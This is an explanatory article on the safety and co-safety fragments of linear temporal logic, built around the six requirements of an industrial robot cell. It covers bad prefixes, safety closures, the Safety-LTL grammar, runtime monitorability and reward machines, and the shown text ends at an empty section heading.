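# Safety and co-safety fragments of linear temporal logic: monitoring and rewarding "never" requirements

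## Hazards, traces and temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run of the system. It can require that some condition never holds, that an event eventually happens, or that one event does not come before another. Every violation of a formula in the safety fragment shows up after finitely many steps, as does every satisfaction of a formula in the co-safety fragment. Engineers use the two fragments to write automatic checks on running machines. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use them to define what the program gains or loses. The safety fragment suits hazard lists particularly well because many of their rules have the form "never do this while that is the case".

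### What a hazard analysis produces

A hazard analysis studies how a system could do harm, ideally before anyone builds it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, wrecked equipment or a failed mission. They then list hazards, which are states or conditions of the system that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For example, two aircraft that fly too close together are in a hazardous state even if they miss each other. Next, the analysts take each command that a controller can issue and ask when issuing, withholding or mistiming it would lead to a hazard. The answers form a list of unsafe control actions. Each entry has to name its context, because an action such as braking is unsafe only in some contexts, such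 as during a normal takeoff.

Inverting an entry gives a constraint on the controller, for example that the automatic brake must not act during a normal takeoff. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for such constraints, "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". Other constraints set a deadline or an order. The brake must act within a set number of seconds after touchdown. In a chemical reactor that needs cooling water whenever catalyst goes in, the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

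No program can check these sentences as written. Somebody first has to define "a normal takeoff" in terms of the signals that the software receives. The sentences also involve the order and timing of events. A photograph of the reactor with both valves open doesn't show which opened first, and a single reading of the brakes doesn't show how long ago the wheels touched the runway. Only the record of the run contains this information, so each entry on the list has to become a statement that is true or false of a run.

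### Propositions, labels and traces

A proposition is a condition, such as "the door is open", that either holds or fails at each step. The labelling function takes the raw data of a step and returns the set of propositions true at that step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where S is the set of states of the environment, A the set of actions, P the set of propositions and 2^P the collection of all subsets of P. The function's inputs are a state, the action taken in it and the resulting state. In their running example, an agent moves around a grid-shaped office, and the proposition for coffee is true when the agent reaches the square with the coffee.

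*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) uses a narrower labelling function, L: S → 2^P, which labels only states. A proposition like "the controller issues a stop command" concerns an action, so under this definition the state itself has to record the latest command.

A trace is the sequence of label sets that a run produces. The trace {door} {door, move} ∅ describes three steps: the door is open, then the door is open and the robot moves, then neither is true. With n propositions there are 2^n possible sets at each step, so six propositions give 64. LTL formulas are about infinite traces, but any observed trace is finite. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) treats this mismatch as the central problem of checking a system while it runs.

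A formula is evaluated only on a run's trace, so any check or reward based on it depends on a good labelling function. For learning, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires that the labels preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward and the end of the episode. If two histories produce the same trace but the robot moved with the door open in only one of them, no check on traces can distinguish them.

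Wrong labels are the other danger. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft brake controller that receives wheel-speed signals. During anti-skid braking, those signals can drop to zero for a moment, and the controller may register the aircraft as stopped while it is still rolling. A proposition "stopped" computed from the same signals would be wrong at those steps, and the verdict of any formula that contains it might be wrong too. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) says that the labelling function grounds abstract propositions in the environment, and in the wheel-speed case that grounding fails. Sometimes the labelling function is not available, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats it as unknown.

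### The temporal operators

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into program verification, which means proving that programs behave as intended. Classical proofs described what a program outputs when it halts, so they didn't suit operating systems, which ought to run indefinitely and respond to requests as they arrive. Pnueli adapted a logic of tenses from philosophy and kept two operators, F ("at some time") and G ("always"). His model covers any system that evolves in discrete steps, such as the robot-driving programs he mentions.

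Today's LTL also has X ("next") and U ("until"). Bauer and colleagues build every formula from propositions and the constant true, using ¬ (not), ∨ (or), X and U. Their definitions work by position in the trace. X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to k − 1. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The remaining operators are abbreviations:

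- F φ = true U φ
- G φ = ¬F ¬φ
- φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ
- ψ R φ = ¬(¬ψ U ¬φ)

In the traces below, the last set repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | ∅ {p} ∅ … | {p} ∅ ∅ … |
| G p (always) | p holds at this step and every later one | {p} {p} {p} … | {p} {p} ∅ … |
| F p (eventually) | p holds at this step or a later one | ∅ ∅ {p} ∅ … | ∅ ∅ ∅ … |
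| p U q (strong until) | q comes, and p holds at every step before it | {p} {p} {q} ∅ … | {p} {p} {p} … |
| p W q (weak until) | p holds until q comes, and q may never come | {p} {p} {p} … | {p} ∅ {q} ∅ … |
| q R p (release) | p holds up to and including the first step with q, and q may never come | {p} {p, q} ∅ … | {p} {q} ∅ … |

Weak until and release differ only at the step where q arrives. On the trace {p} {q} ∅ … the formula p W q is true, because p may lapse once q is there, while q R p is false, because p has to last through that step. Weakening p to "p or q" removes the difference:

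p W q = q R (p ∨ q)

To see why, suppose first that q holds at some step. The right-hand side requires p ∨ q at every step up to and including the first one where q holds. Since q is false before that step, p has to hold until then, and at that step q alone is enough. If q never holds, p ∨ q has to hold forever, so p does too. In both cases these are the conditions for p W q. The identity is useful because the syntactic safety fragment has release as a basic operator and lacks W, so rules about order are written in this form.

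### A robot cell and its six requirements

Take an industrial robot in a fenced cell with a door. Six propositions describe a step:

- *door*: the door is open
- *move*: the robot is moving
- *scan*: a scan of the cell completes at this step
- *alarm*: an alarm goes off
- *stop*: the controller issues a stop command
- *docked*: the robot is in its dock

| Name | Requirement in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
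| R1 | Never move while the door is open | G ¬(move ∧ door) |
| R2 | Never move before the scan is done | ¬move W scan |
| R3 | After the door has been open, do not move before a new scan | G(door → (¬move W scan)) |
| R4 | After an alarm, issue a stop within 3 steps | G(alarm → stop within 3 steps) |
| R5 | After an alarm, issue a stop eventually | G(alarm → F stop) |
| R6 | Reach the dock at some point | F docked |

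R1 is Thomas's template with movement as the command and an open door as the context. It is an invariance requirement, meaning it has the form "this condition never holds".

R2 is an ordering requirement and deliberately uses the weak until. If the scanner is broken and the robot stays still forever, nothing dangerous has happened and R2 holds. The same run would violate ¬move U scan, which requires the scan to happen eventually. People easily confuse the two. Bauer and colleagues use ¬p U init to express that nothing bad happens before a program calls its init function, but that formula also requires the call to happen. R2 allows the robot to start moving at the same step the scan completes. An engineer who wants to rule that out can write scan R ¬move instead.

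After the first scan, R2 places no restriction on the run. R3 applies the rule again each time somebody opens the door, but this depends on the label *scan* being true only at the step where a scan completes. If the labelling function kept *scan* true after the first scan, an open door at any later step would satisfy R3 immediately, with no new scan. Even with the correct label, a scan that completes in the middle of a long door opening does not count, because the next step with the door open starts the wait again.

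"Within 3 steps" looks like an addition to the logic, but it is shorthand. Counting the step of the alarm and the three after it, R4 in full is

G(alarm → (stop ∨ X stop ∨ X X stop ∨ X X X stop))

which is ordinary LTL. Nesting the operators, as in stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X stop)), saves some of the repetition: three X's in place of six. If the controller takes a step every 100 milliseconds, the deadline is 300 milliseconds after the alarm step.

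R5 drops the deadline. It has the form G(p → F q), which Pnueli used to express that a system responds to every request. He left aside whether the response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Response time is the main concern for an alarm in a robot cell, but R5 is on the list mainly because engineers do write requirements this way. Any run that satisfies R4 also satisfies R5, but not vice versa.

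Consider how the six fare on this run, with steps numbered from 0:

∅ {scan} {move} {move, alarm} {move} {stop} {door} {move}

The scan at step 1 comes before the first movement at step 2, so R2 is permanently satisfied. The stop at step 5 is two steps after the alarm, in time for R4. R1 has not been violated so far. The run violates R3 at step 7 because the door was open at step 6 and the robot moves with no new scan in between. No continuation can undo this, so the eight steps are a bad prefix for R3. R6 is undecided because the robot may still reach its dock.

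### Safety and liveness

The usual names for the two sides of this list, safety and liveness, come from Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of his examples, a program passes messages through a buffer, and a safety property is that it never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when its input is correct. Lamport took both words from the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, where they have different meanings. He remarks in a later note on the paper that the liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property in his sense.

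"Safety" here is a technical term with no special connection to harm. The rule against overfilling a message buffer is a safety property, though an overfull buffer may hurt nobody. R5 exists to protect people but is a liveness property. R4 is a safety property, like R1, R2 and R3, even though it is worded as a requirement that something must happen, because missing its deadline is a bad event that occurs at a definite step.

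### The terms of reinforcement learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns to each state a probability for every action. At each step the agent draws an action from its policy, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. One run, from a starting state until the process ends, is an episode. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 ten steps ahead lowers the sum by about 0.35.

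An ordinary reward function can penalise a breach of R1 because the breach occurs within a single transition, when the robot moves while the door is open. For R2, the same movement from the same position is a violation before the scan and harmless after it, so unless the state records the scan, no function of state, action and next state can distinguish the two cases. A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads the propositions and emits a reward at each transition, can keep track of whether the scan has happened. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the policy depend on both the automaton's state and the environment's. Over these pairs of states, the reward again depends only on the current transition.

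## Why a broken "never" rule shows up in a finite prefix

The eight steps of the example run were enough to prove that the robot had violated R3, while R6 was still undecided. Whether a finite record can prove a violation depends on the requirement. For rules like R1 and R2, every violation can be proved from a finite record.

### Bad and good prefixes

In this theory a property is a set of infinite traces, and a formula stands for the set of traces that satisfy it. If u is a finite trace and w an infinite one, then uw is the infinite trace that starts with u and goes on with w. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define the following terms for a property L:

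- A finite trace u is a bad prefix for L if uw lies outside L for every infinite trace w.
- A bad prefix is minimal if no shorter prefix of it is bad.
- A finite trace u is a good prefix for L if uw lies in L for every infinite trace w.
- L is a safety property if every infinite trace outside L has a bad prefix.
- L is a co-safety property if every infinite trace in L has a good prefix.

The word "every" matters in the last two definitions. If a single violating trace has no bad prefix, L is not a safety property, even if all its other violations show up immediately.

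Bad prefixes also stay bad as the run goes on, and good prefixes stay good, because every continuation of the longer prefix is part of a continuation of the shorter one. A monitor is a program that follows a run and reports when it has violated or satisfied a requirement. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that once a monitor has correctly reported either result, no later step can overturn it.

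The definition of safety comes from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985). Lamport had described a safety property as one that forbids something from happening, and Alpern and Schneider put only two restrictions on that "something". It has to be irremediable, because a run that could recover from it would not yet have broken the rule, and it has to happen at an identifiable point in the run.

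Lamport had published a formal definition of safety shortly before. It assumed that repeating a step, known as stuttering, never changes whether a property holds. Alpern and Schneider dropped this assumption, so R4 counts as a safety property under their definition even though it is sensitive to stuttering. If the stop comes exactly three steps after the alarm, the run meets the deadline, but repeating one of the steps in between pushes the stop past it.

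### Where to cut a violating run

Any infinite trace that violates R1, G ¬(move ∧ door), has a first step i at which the robot moves while the door is open. Every continuation of the trace's first i + 1 steps contains that step, so it also violates R1. Those i + 1 steps are therefore a bad prefix. Since every violating trace has such a prefix, R1 is a safety property, and the same argument covers every invariance requirement. The prefix is also minimal, because if we remove step i, no forbidden step is left, and a robot that stays still from then on satisfies R1.

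R2, ¬move W scan, takes slightly more work because it forbids movement only before the first scan. The formula abbreviates (¬move U scan) ∨ G ¬move, so a trace that violates R2 makes both halves false. Since G ¬move is false, the robot moves at some step. Let j be the first such step. No scan completes at or before step j, because if one completed at step k ≤ j, the robot would be still at every step before k, and ¬move U scan would be true.

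So the first j + 1 steps end in a movement and contain no scan. In every continuation of them, G ¬move is false because the robot moves at step j, and ¬move U scan is false because any scan comes after that movement. Every continuation therefore violates R2, so these steps are a bad prefix. The prefix is minimal because the steps before step j contain no movement, and continuing them without any movement satisfies R2.

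R3 reduces to R2. A trace violates R3 only if the door is open at some step and the rest of the trace, starting from that step, violates ¬move W scan, so we can cut the trace as we did for R2. If a trace violates R4, some alarm is not followed by a stop in time, and we cut the trace three steps after that alarm, when the deadline passes. The prefix ending at the alarm is not bad, because a stop may still follow.

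A list of such rules is also a safety property, because a run that breaks the list breaks at least one rule, and any bad prefix for that rule is a bad prefix for the list.

These proofs don't limit how long an observer may have to wait to see a violation, because the door may stay shut for a million steps before the robot first moves with it open. They also don't show that a monitor can warn of a violation in advance. The minimal bad prefix for R1 ends at the step where the robot is already moving with the door open, so even a monitor that reports it immediately reports a violation that has already happened.

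### Confirming a requirement is refuting its negation

If u is a bad prefix of a formula φ, no continuation of u satisfies φ. Every continuation then satisfies ¬φ, so u is a good prefix of ¬φ. The converse also holds, so the bad prefixes of φ are exactly the good prefixes of ¬φ. Therefore, φ is a safety property if and only if ¬φ is a co-safety property.

R6, F docked, therefore needs no separate proof. Its negation, G ¬docked, is an invariance requirement and hence a safety property, so R6 is a co-safety property. Its good prefixes are the finite traces in which the robot has docked at least once. Similarly, a program that detects a violation of R1 also confirms F(move ∧ door).

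A safety property can also have good prefixes. If a scan completes before the robot has moved, R2 holds whatever comes next, so {scan} is a good prefix for R2. R2 is still not a co-safety property, because the trace ∅ ∅ ∅ … satisfies it but has no good prefix. After any finite part of that trace, the robot could still move without a scan.

### Why no finite run settles R5

R5, G(alarm → F stop), requires a stop at some point after every alarm. Take any finite run u at all and consider two ways in which it might go on:

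- The controller issues a stop at every later step: u {stop} {stop} {stop} … Every alarm in u now has a stop after it, so R5 holds.
- The alarm goes off at every later step and no stop ever comes: u {alarm} {alarm} {alarm} … These alarms go unanswered, so R5 fails.

The first continuation shows that u is not a bad prefix. Even if the alarm has been sounding for a week, the stop could come at the next step. The second continuation shows that u is not a good prefix. Since u was arbitrary, R5 has no bad prefixes and no good ones. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the same argument for the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, and concludes that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it.

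Alpern and Schneider used the first half of this argument as their definition of liveness. A property is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes.

R6 is also a liveness property, since the robot can always dock later, but unlike R5, it can be confirmed by a finite run. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) has separate classes for refutation and confirmation. It classifies R5 as both "never finitely refutable" and "never finitely satisfiable", and R6 as never finitely refutable but always finitely satisfiable.

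The definitions range over all infinite traces, including many that no actual machine would generate, so the real robot might not be able to produce both continuations. Knowledge about the machine can settle questions that the trace alone leaves open. *Runtime Verification* gives the example of a system that idles for a while and then does one of two things. Either an error occurs and the system shows the signal r from then on, or the error never occurs and the system shows the signal s from then on. The requirement that an error eventually occurs has no bad prefix if any continuation is allowed, but an observer who knows how this system works can rule the error out on seeing s.

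The same could apply to R5 if, for example, the engineers knew that the controller cannot issue commands after a power cut, and the trace recorded power cuts. An unanswered alarm followed by a power cut would then prove a violation. But the proof holds only if the engineers' model of the controller is correct. If they don't know how a machine works, the monitor has to treat every continuation as possible.

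### Cases that test the definitions

The strong version of the ordering requirement, ¬move U scan, is not a safety property. The run with the broken scanner, ∅ ∅ ∅ …, violates it but has no bad prefix, because after any number of these empty steps a scan could still complete and make the formula true.

The formula ¬move U scan does have bad prefixes on other traces. One is {move}, since a robot that moves at the first step without a scan has permanently broken the rule. So the formula isn't a liveness property either. Amjad and colleagues call properties with at least one bad prefix "bad monitorable" and show that this class is strictly larger than the class of safety properties. Finding one run that triggers the monitor's alarm therefore doesn't show that the monitor will catch every violation.

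The weak and strong versions have the same bad prefixes, which are the finite traces in which the robot has moved with no scan at or before that step. They also have the same good prefixes, which are the traces in which a scan completes with no earlier movement. Bauer and colleagues built a monitor for a strong formula of this kind, ¬spawn U init, which requires a program to finish initializing before it starts any threads. The monitor reports a violation if a thread starts first, reports success if initialization comes first, and stays undecided until one of these happens. A monitor for the weak version would give the same reports at every step.

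The two formulas disagree only about runs in which neither event ever occurs, and nobody can observe such a run to its end. The choice still matters for proving in advance that the robot satisfies its requirements, because only the strong version requires a proof that the scanner eventually finishes.

As a contrasting example, Kupferman and Vardi give the set containing only the two sequences 000… and 111… over the symbols 0 and 1. This set is a safety property even though it forbids neither symbol, because any other sequence contains 01 or 10, and no continuation can undo that change. For the robot cell, the corresponding requirement is that the door stays as it was at the start, G door ∨ G ¬door. In a violating run, the prefix ending at the first step where the door changes is enough to show the violation.

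This formula joins two safety properties with "or", which always gives a safety property. A trace that violates both halves has a bad prefix for each, and the longer of the two prefixes is bad for both. This argument fails with infinitely many alternatives, because there may be no longest prefix. For example, R6 amounts to "docked at step 0, or at step 1, or at step 2" and so on forever. Each alternative is a safety property, because checking a single step decides whether it holds, but R6 is not.

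X p is both a safety and a co-safety property. The second step of the trace decides it, so the first two steps always form either a good or a bad prefix. A property that a fixed number of steps always decides, as here, is called finitary. "A stop within 3 steps of the start" is also finitary, because the first four steps decide it. R4 is not finitary, because it requires a stop within 3 steps of every alarm, and a later alarm may always go unanswered.

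A last example from Kupferman and Vardi is G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). A single step without p is already a bad prefix, because q would have to be both true and false at the next step. The formula has the same bad prefixes as G p because it is true of the same traces, and bad prefixes depend only on which traces a formula allows. Software that analyzes only the formula's syntax may take longer to detect the violation.

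### The safety closure

A finite record is enough to prove some violations of ¬move U scan but not others. To state exactly which, Amjad and colleagues use the safety closure of a property P, which is the set of infinite traces that have no bad prefix. A finite prefix is bad for P if every infinite trace that begins with it is outside P.

The closure contains P, since no trace in P has a bad prefix. It is also a safety property. Any trace outside the closure has a prefix u that is bad for P. Every trace that begins with u is therefore outside the closure, so u is also bad for the closure.

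The closure of P is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let Q be any safety property that contains P. A trace outside Q has a prefix with no continuation in Q, and therefore none in P. That prefix is bad for P, so the trace is also outside the closure. The closure is therefore contained in Q. It follows that P is a safety property exactly when it equals its closure.

R5 has no bad prefixes, so its closure is the set of all traces. The closure of ¬move U scan is the set of traces in which the robot moves only if a scan has occurred at or before that step. These are the traces that satisfy ¬move W scan, so taking the closure of the strong until gives the weak until, which keeps the order but no longer requires a scan to occur.

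| Requirement | A bad prefix | A good prefix | Safety closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, G ¬(move ∧ door) | {move, door} | none | R1 |
| R2, ¬move W scan | {move} | {scan} | R2 |
| R3, G(door → (¬move W scan)) | {door} {move} | none | R3 |
| R4, G(alarm → stop within 3 steps) | {alarm} ∅ ∅ ∅ | none | R4 |
| R5, G(alarm → F stop) | none | none | all traces |
| R6, F docked | none | {docked} | all traces |
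| ¬move U scan | {move} | {scan} | R2 |

The word "closure" comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies limits and nearness. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two traces as 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of steps on which they agree before they first differ. If the robot idles for n steps, completes a scan and then idles forever, its run satisfies ¬move U scan. As n grows, these runs agree with the all-idle run ∅ ∅ ∅ … on more steps, so their distance from it, 2^−n, shrinks to zero. The all-idle run is their limit, but it violates the formula. Taking the closure of a property adds any missing limits of its traces, and a safety property already contains all of them.

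An observer who watches a run step by step and must never report a false violation has to wait for a bad prefix. After any other prefix, the run might still satisfy the requirement. An observer who recognises bad prefixes can therefore report every run outside the closure, at its minimal bad prefix. Runs in the closure have no bad prefix, so the observer can never report them, even if they violate the requirement.

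An observer can catch every violation of a safety property, because each one shows up in a finite prefix. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives this as the reason safety properties suit monitoring so well, and adds that many commonly used liveness properties cannot be monitored. For ¬move U scan, the observer misses only the violations in which the robot never moves and the scan never happens. For R5, it misses every violation. A timeout, such as a report after one minute without a stop, would help, but it would also cause false alarms unless the engineers put the deadline into the requirement itself.

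There is a similar limit on what a finite prefix can confirm. Amjad and colleagues define the guarantee kernel of P as the largest co-safety property inside P ("guarantee" is another name for co-safety). It contains the traces that some finite prefix proves to be in P. The kernel of the weak until ¬move W scan is the strong until ¬move U scan, whose closure is ¬move W scan.

### Splitting a requirement into a safety part and a liveness part

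Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the closure of P. The liveness property, L, is the union of P and all the traces outside the closure.

A trace in both the closure and L must be in P, because the only other traces in L are outside the closure. Conversely, every trace in P is in both. L is also a liveness property, which means that every finite trace u has a continuation in L. If u is not a bad prefix for P, some continuation of u is in P and therefore in L. If u is a bad prefix, all its continuations are outside the closure and therefore in L.

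Alpern and Schneider's proof used topology, following a suggestion by Gordon Plotkin. Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem again using prefixes, and checked their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step.

For R1 the split is trivial, since the safety part is R1 itself and the liveness part allows every trace. For R5, the safety part allows every trace and the liveness part is R5 itself. When ¬move U scan is split, neither part is trivial. Its safety part is ¬move W scan. Alpern and Schneider give the liveness part that most people would choose, which for the robot is F scan, meaning that it eventually scans. The construction in the proof gives a weaker liveness part, F(move ∨ scan), which requires only that the robot eventually moves or scans. Both are correct, because the safety part already requires a scan at or before the first movement, so a robot that satisfies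 it and eventually moves or scans must scan.

In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), Alpern and Schneider split properties into safety and liveness parts using deterministic Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if they pass through accepting states infinitely often. For ¬move U scan, two states are enough. The automaton stays in its initial waiting state while nothing happens. A scan takes it to an accepting done state, which it never leaves. The waiting state has no transition for a movement without a scan, so the automaton rejects the trace if one occurs there.

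We get the safety part by deleting every state that cannot reach an accepting state and making all the remaining states accepting. Here the waiting state can reach the done state, so it stays and becomes accepting. The automaton now also accepts a run that waits forever, which is the difference between U and W. We get the liveness part by keeping the waiting state non-accepting and adding an accepting state that the automaton enters on any missing transition and never leaves. The result accepts a trace as soon as the robot moves or scans, so it recognises F(move ∨ scan).

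A second, less well-known theorem in the same 1985 paper is that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible steps. This is rather awkward for anyone who checks requirements one at a time. For R1, the first property allows all traces that satisfy R1 and all those that end in {stop} forever. The second allows all traces that satisfy R1 and all those that end in ∅ forever. Any finite run can be extended to end either way, so neither property has a bad prefix. But no trace ends both ways, so their intersection is R1, which has many bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

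Nobody would write R1 like that, but the effect also occurs with ordinary rules. Suppose the list contains R6, which requires the robot to reach its dock at some point, and somebody adds the rule that the robot must not dock after an alarm, G(alarm → G ¬docked). If an alarm goes off before the robot has docked, neither rule is broken yet. A monitor for R6 alone will never report a violation, and a monitor for the new rule will report one only if the robot docks. But the two rules can no longer both be satisfied, so the run up to and including the alarm is a bad prefix for their conjunction. A monitor for the conjunction can report this at the alarm.

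## The two fragments and what they can express

We reasoned about the traces of R1 to R4 one rule at a time. A hazard list can have hundreds of entries, so engineers need a test that works on the formula itself. The grammars of Safety-LTL and coSafety-LTL provide one. Every formula in Safety-LTL expresses a safety property, and every formula in coSafety-LTL expresses a co-safety property.

### The grammars

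Both grammars assume negation normal form, in which ¬ stands only directly in front of propositions. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, define the fragments in essentially this way, where p is any proposition and the bars separate the permitted ways of building a formula:

- Safety-LTL: φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ R φ
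- coSafety-LTL: φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Both fragments can express the constants true and false, as p ∨ ¬p and p ∧ ¬p. Safety-LTL can therefore express G, because G φ = false R φ. It can also express weak until, because p W q = q R (p ∨ q). coSafety-LTL can express F, because F φ = true U φ. The paper's abstract and introduction swap until and release, so its formal definition is the one to rely on.

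The following rules bring any LTL formula into negation normal form, once we have replaced each implication a → b by ¬a ∨ b:

- ¬¬φ = φ
- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) = ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) = ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ
- ¬X φ = X ¬φ
- ¬(φ U ψ) = ¬φ R ¬ψ and ¬(φ R ψ) = ¬φ U ¬ψ
- ¬G φ = F ¬φ and ¬F φ = G ¬φ

No rule copies a part of the formula, so the length hardly changes. The rules also turn every U into an R and every R into a U, so the negation of a Safety-LTL formula is a coSafety-LTL formula and vice versa. For the robot cell they give:

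| Requirement | Negation normal form | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | G(¬move ∨ ¬door) | Safety-LTL |
| R2 | scan R (¬move ∨ scan) | Safety-LTL |
| R3 | G(¬door ∨ (scan R (¬move ∨ scan))) | Safety-LTL |
| R4 | G(¬alarm ∨ stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X stop))) | Safety-LTL |
| R5 | G(¬alarm ∨ F stop) | neither |
| R6 | F docked | coSafety-LTL |
| Strong form of R2 | ¬move U scan | coSafety-LTL |

R5 fits neither grammar because it has an F inside a G, which amounts to an until inside a release. The negation of R2 is ¬scan U (move ∧ ¬scan), which is true if the robot moves at some step and no scan has completed by then. A formula whose only temporal operator is X fits both grammars. It is finitary, since the deepest nesting of X's determines how many steps must be checked.

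### Why the safety grammar yields only safety properties

We prove by induction that every trace that violates a Safety-LTL formula has a bad prefix for it. We assume the claim for the parts of a formula and derive it for the whole.

- **p and ¬p.** The first step decides these, so if it violates the formula, it is already a bad prefix.
- **φ ∧ ψ.** As with a list of rules, a bad prefix for either part is bad for the whole.
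- **φ ∨ ψ.** As with G door ∨ G ¬door, the longer of the two bad prefixes is bad for the whole.
- **X φ.** The trace from step 1 onwards violates φ and so begins with a bad prefix for φ. If we put step 0 in front, we get a bad prefix for X φ.
- **ψ R φ.** In a violating trace, φ fails at some step k, and ψ fails at every step before k. By assumption, finitely many steps from step k on are enough to prove that φ fails there. The same is true of ψ at each of the steps 0 to k − 1. That makes k + 1 finite stretches of the trace. Let m be the last step that any of them reaches. In every continuation of steps 0 to m, φ still fails at k and ψ still fails at every step before it, so these steps are a bad prefix.

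The release case works because there are only k + 1 stretches, so all of them have ended by some step. But a trace can violate φ U ψ because ψ fails at every step, which gives infinitely many stretches. There may then be no step by which all of them have ended, as with F docked.

Cimatti and colleagues use the dual induction on coSafety-LTL, which they find easier because they only have to show that a good prefix exists. The result for Safety-LTL follows by negation.

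### Rules about the past

There is another way to write safety properties, and for rules about order it is often closer to how people talk. It uses operators that look backwards from the current step:

- Y φ ("yesterday"): there is a previous step, and φ held at it.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ held at this step or an earlier one, and φ has held at every step after that, up to and including this one.
- O φ ("once") = true S φ: φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
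- H φ ("historically") = ¬O ¬φ: φ holds now and held at every earlier step.

With these operators, R2 and R3 become

R2 = G(move → O scan)

R3 = G(move → ((¬door S scan) ∨ H ¬door))

R2 now reads "whenever the robot moves, a scan has completed". R3 reads "whenever the robot moves, the door has stayed shut since some scan, or it has never been open". If the door is open at the step where a scan completes, that scan still counts, as it does in the original formula. In the example run, the condition inside the G first fails at step 7, where the minimal bad prefix ends.

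R4 needs a little more care, because its deadline lies ahead of the alarm. We state it from the deadline, looking back:

R4 = G ¬(Y Y Y alarm ∧ ¬stop ∧ ¬Y stop ∧ ¬Y Y stop ∧ ¬Y Y Y stop)

All of these have the form G α, where α contains no future operators. Any such formula is a safety property because whether α holds at step i depends only on steps 0 to i, so no continuation can undo a failure. However, α can first fail after a violation has already become inevitable. For example, G ¬Y door forbids the door ever to be open, but ¬Y door fails one step after the door opens.

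### Every safety property that LTL can define

The soundness proof leaves open whether the grammar is too narrow, so that some safety property might have an LTL formula but no Safety-LTL formula. There is no such property. For any property that LTL can define, these three statements are equivalent:

- It is a safety property.
- Some Safety-LTL formula defines it.
- Some formula G α defines it, where α uses only past operators.

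The same holds for co-safety with coSafety-LTL and F α. The strong until ¬move U scan, for example, equals F(scan ∧ ¬Y O move).

The theorem is due to Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992). According to Cimatti and colleagues, the original proof was only a sketch and relied on two difficult translations from separate sources. The result was so little known that some authors still presented the question as open in 2021. Cimatti and colleagues supplied a compact proof of the step from the past form to the grammar. *Automaton-based Characterisations of First Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (2026) takes it as known that formulas G α capture the safety properties.

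To write a safety property in the past form G α, let α be true exactly when the trace so far is not a bad prefix. Then G α holds on exactly the traces without a bad prefix, which are the traces that satisfy the property. The hard part is to show that past operators can always express such an α if the property has an LTL formula.

To get from the past form to the grammar, Cimatti and colleagues work with co-safety. A trace satisfies F α if α holds at the end of some finite prefix, regardless of what follows. They replace α with an ordinary LTL formula, evaluated forwards from the start of that prefix. But this formula may contain a G, as in "no scan up to the end of the prefix", and coSafety-LTL has neither G nor a marker for the end of the prefix.

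So they go through first-order logic, in which variables stand for steps. The negation of R2 becomes "there is a step y at which the robot moves, and no scan completes at any step z up to y". In their version of the logic, "there is" may range over all later steps, but "for every" may range only over the steps between two already named steps. They prove that every such statement can be written as a list of successive steps, with a condition for each step and one for each gap between steps. These lists translate directly into nested untils. The list for the negation of R2 gives ¬scan U (move ∧ ¬scan), and negating that formula gives R2 in the safety grammar.

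The theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but not that it is short. The growth in this last translation is nonelementary, meaning no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. The theorem also covers only properties that LTL can define. "The robot is still at every even-numbered step" is a safety property, but neither form can express it because LTL cannot count steps modulo two.

Engineers can combine the two styles in one formula. *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (2026) states that formulas in negation normal form that mix past and future operators, without until, express exactly the same properties as formulas of the form G α. G(Y door → (¬move W scan)), with the weak until written in its release form, is therefore a safety property.

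### The same grammar on finite traces

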